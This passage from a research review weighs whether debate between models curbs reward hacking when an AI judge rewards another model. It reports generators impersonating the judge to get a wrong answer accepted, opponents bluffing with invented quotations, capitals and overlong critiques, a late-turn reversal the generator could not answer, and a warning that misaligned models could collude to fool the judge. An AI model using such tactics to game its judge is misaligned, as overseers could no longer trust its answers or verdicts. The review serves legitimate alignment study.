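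| Judge who also reads an opponent | 74.7% | Stable for much longer | Stays near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Not applicable | Levels off |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues reasonably consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points, since a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

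The generator trained on the judge alone learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or the opponent. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of its answers contained such comments, and 60% of the way through, nearly all did. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order, while the secretary types from the top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the rest. The generator answered 128 and added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the name for the opponent, which this version didn't have.

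The judge accepted this answer, but the correct one is 704. The generator's solution always had letter 9 typed first after lunch. Letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may be typed before, between or after the other remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training.

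With an opponent, the generator didn't develop this habit, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The opponent could be useful. In one case, the generator minimised an expression by assuming that a certain sum could reach its lower bound. The opponent pointed out that an equation would then have only one real root when the problem required three, and the judge checked this and rejected the answer.

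The 45% is a rough figure because the comparison pools three runs without an opponent and four with one, and there was only one run on true answers. The analysis also treats several answers to the same problem as independent, which overstates the certainty that debate's peak is higher. For stability, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in debate, where only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Some of the delay in reward hacking may come from this gentler training.

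Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the generator learned to exploit it sooner. When the generator had to number its steps and keep them short, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### The opponent exploits the judge too

These results depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the opponent wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The main experiments capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the opponent's reward if it went over. All three limits worked about equally well, but a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle mistake.

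Even with the limit, the opponent used bold type and capitals and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. It also complained about small ambiguities in the problems, such as whether a number had to be real. It often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did later. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the opponent has a natural advantage because it can tailor its critique to an answer it has already seen, while the generator has to prepare for any critique.

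Instructions made little difference to this behaviour. In most runs, the researchers told the opponent to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, while in another they told it to argue against the solution as strongly as it could. Both opponents ended up behaving the same way because both earned a reward of 1 − r. The reward also overrode an instruction telling the generator to give wrong answers. The generator obeyed at first, sometimes writing its plan where the judge could read it, but training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak.

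Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the opponent to a motivated defence lawyer and don't regard its lying as a failure in itself. After training, they keep only the generator's first answer, so in their view the critiques matter only through their effect on that answer.

Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, gives this view some support. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both generator and opponent on easier maths problems, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. The opponent learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a version with an extra exchange, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then condemned it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers, yet the generator's accuracy kept rising, and with the Llama judge it ended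 higher than without an opponent.

These two trends are compatible because the training compared each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Suppose the opponent persuades the judge to reject most answers, so that it accepts only 10% of correct ones and 2% of wrong ones. A correct answer still earns 0.08 more than a wrong one on average, so training still favours it. If a judge without an opponent accepted 95% of correct answers and 92% of wrong ones, the difference would be only 0.03. An opponent can therefore improve the generator while making the judge less accurate on correct answers, as long as it lowers the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more. If the opponent persuades the judge to reject every answer, the difference is zero and the generator has nothing to learn from.

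Wells and colleagues' published accuracy curves come from a single random seed, so they show that this can happen but not how reliably. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their own results were better partly because their problems were harder and their models stronger. The Qwen opponent could also write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the length of the longest critique in the Gemini experiments, and that difference may matter just as much.

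### When does a critique help a weak judge?

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without an opponent, the generator exploited this judge sooner, much as in Wang's experiments with weaker judges. Adding an opponent delayed this, but the judge believed the opponent's crude bluffs, which included invented quotations from the solution and claims that the generator had misread the question.

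Letting the generator rebut the critique made the judge's verdicts more reliable here and brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a single critique. The rebuttals were not examples of good reasoning, since the generator also started writing in capitals and accusing the opponent of dishonesty. With the normal judge, adding a rebuttal did not help in preliminary runs. Rebuttals seem most useful when the opponent can bluff successfully.

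Another experiment tested how easily an honest player can persuade the judge. The researchers froze the generator and trained only the second player, using true answers. It learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the true verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

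This is some evidence against the premise that lies are easier to refute than to tell, although the test isn't direct because the player also had to defend correct solutions. The judging rule may also partly explain the result. In the original game, exposing one false statement is enough to win. Here the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number, so an opponent that finds a real mistake may also have to show what the correct answer is.

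*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies the judge without training any models. A stronger model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker one judged the answers. In the control condition, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In debate, a second copy of that model could agree or disagree with it. The gains below are in macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

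| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, without → with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

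In the first three pairs, debate cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points and left its false-negative rate roughly unchanged. A simpler prompt halved the gain for the first pair, to 7.3 points. In the last two pairs, debate had no significant effect, and the judges tended to summarise the opponent's objections instead of testing them.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps when the opponent is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the opponent's objections as claims to check. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to separate the effect of either condition from that of general ability. Adding a rebuttal round changed almost nothing, as with Kenton and colleagues' normal judge. But Elasky and colleagues'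 opponents were untrained and could agree with the answer, so they had less incentive to bluff.

### Does the opponent have to learn?

If one critique provides most of the benefit, an untrained opponent might be enough, but the evidence conflicts. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment (2026) found that an untrained opponent brought nearly all the benefit and that optimising it added little. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with a frozen opponent did no better than training on the judge alone, and conclude that the opponent must train alongside the generator.

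The Arcadia researchers used best-of-n sampling as a cheap substitute for training. For each of 28 questions, they drew 50 solutions, mainly from the model Sonnet 4.6, and 50 critiques of each solution. Let J(a, c) be the judge's score for solution a after reading critique c. A fully optimised opponent picks the critique that lowers the score most, and a fully optimised generator picks the solution that survives best:

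max over a of min over c of J(a, c).

The experiments varied the strength of selection for each player by changing how many samples its output was chosen from. On programming problems without an opponent, stronger selection by the generator raised the judge's score and lowered accuracy. Adding one ordinary critique removed this effect. Replacing it with the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no difference to accuracy on programming problems, puzzles or formal proofs. A rebuttal helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

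Suppose the judge scores a wrong solution at 0.8 and a correct one at 0.7. An ordinary critique lowers the scores to 0.3 and 0.6, so the correct solution now wins. The most damaging critique lowers them further, to 0.2 and 0.5, but the correct solution still wins. Optimising the opponent improves the choice only if it changes which solution scores highest.

Arcadia Alignment calls its result inconclusive, because the estimates were too noisy to detect small benefits and the generator might need stronger optimisation before a better opponent matters. Best-of-n also treats each question separately, whereas reinforcement learning can discover one trick that works on every question, as impersonating the judge did. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than skill at maths, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes everywhere.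 A frozen opponent would give the generator time to find a trick that gets past both the opponent and the judge.

The opponents' starting ability may also explain part of the disagreement. Sonnet 4.6 argued before weaker open-weight judges that gave single-token verdicts, so it probably met the first of Elasky and colleagues' conditions from the start. The Gemini generator began slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems, and an untrained opponent of similar ability would have added little. But this explanation is hard to check because Kenton and colleagues give no figures for their frozen opponents. In *RLAC*, a frozen adversary fell behind the generator, yet the generator's final accuracy was about as high as with a trained adversary.

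### Does debate remove the incentive to please the judge?

Debate doesn't remove this incentive, because both players' rewards still depend on the judge's verdict. But a convincing wrong answer now also has to survive an attack from a player that gains by exposing it. This favours correct answers if real objections persuade the judge more often than invented ones do, which is a weaker form of the original premise. This condition seems to have held for the normal Gemini judge when critiques were short, and to have failed when they could be any length.

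The outcome therefore depends on a balance between two players that both try to please the judge, and designers have to maintain that balance through word limits, the order of turns and the number of rebuttals. In the Gemini experiments, true answers weren't part of the reward, but researchers used them to see that accuracy collapsed without a word limit and held up with one. On a task without known answers, designers could still notice an opponent that wins nearly every time. But they couldn't tell from an even score that the verdicts were right, because a judge choosing at random would also produce an even score. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of the true answers, but it might share the weaker judge's errors.

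The balance also requires that both players keep trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. They expect debate to work best if it begins before models are inclined to do this, because the rewards then discourage cooperation from the start. None of these experiments tested whether that protection lasts, or how capable players behave when arguments are too complicated for either side to check, which is the case Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol for.
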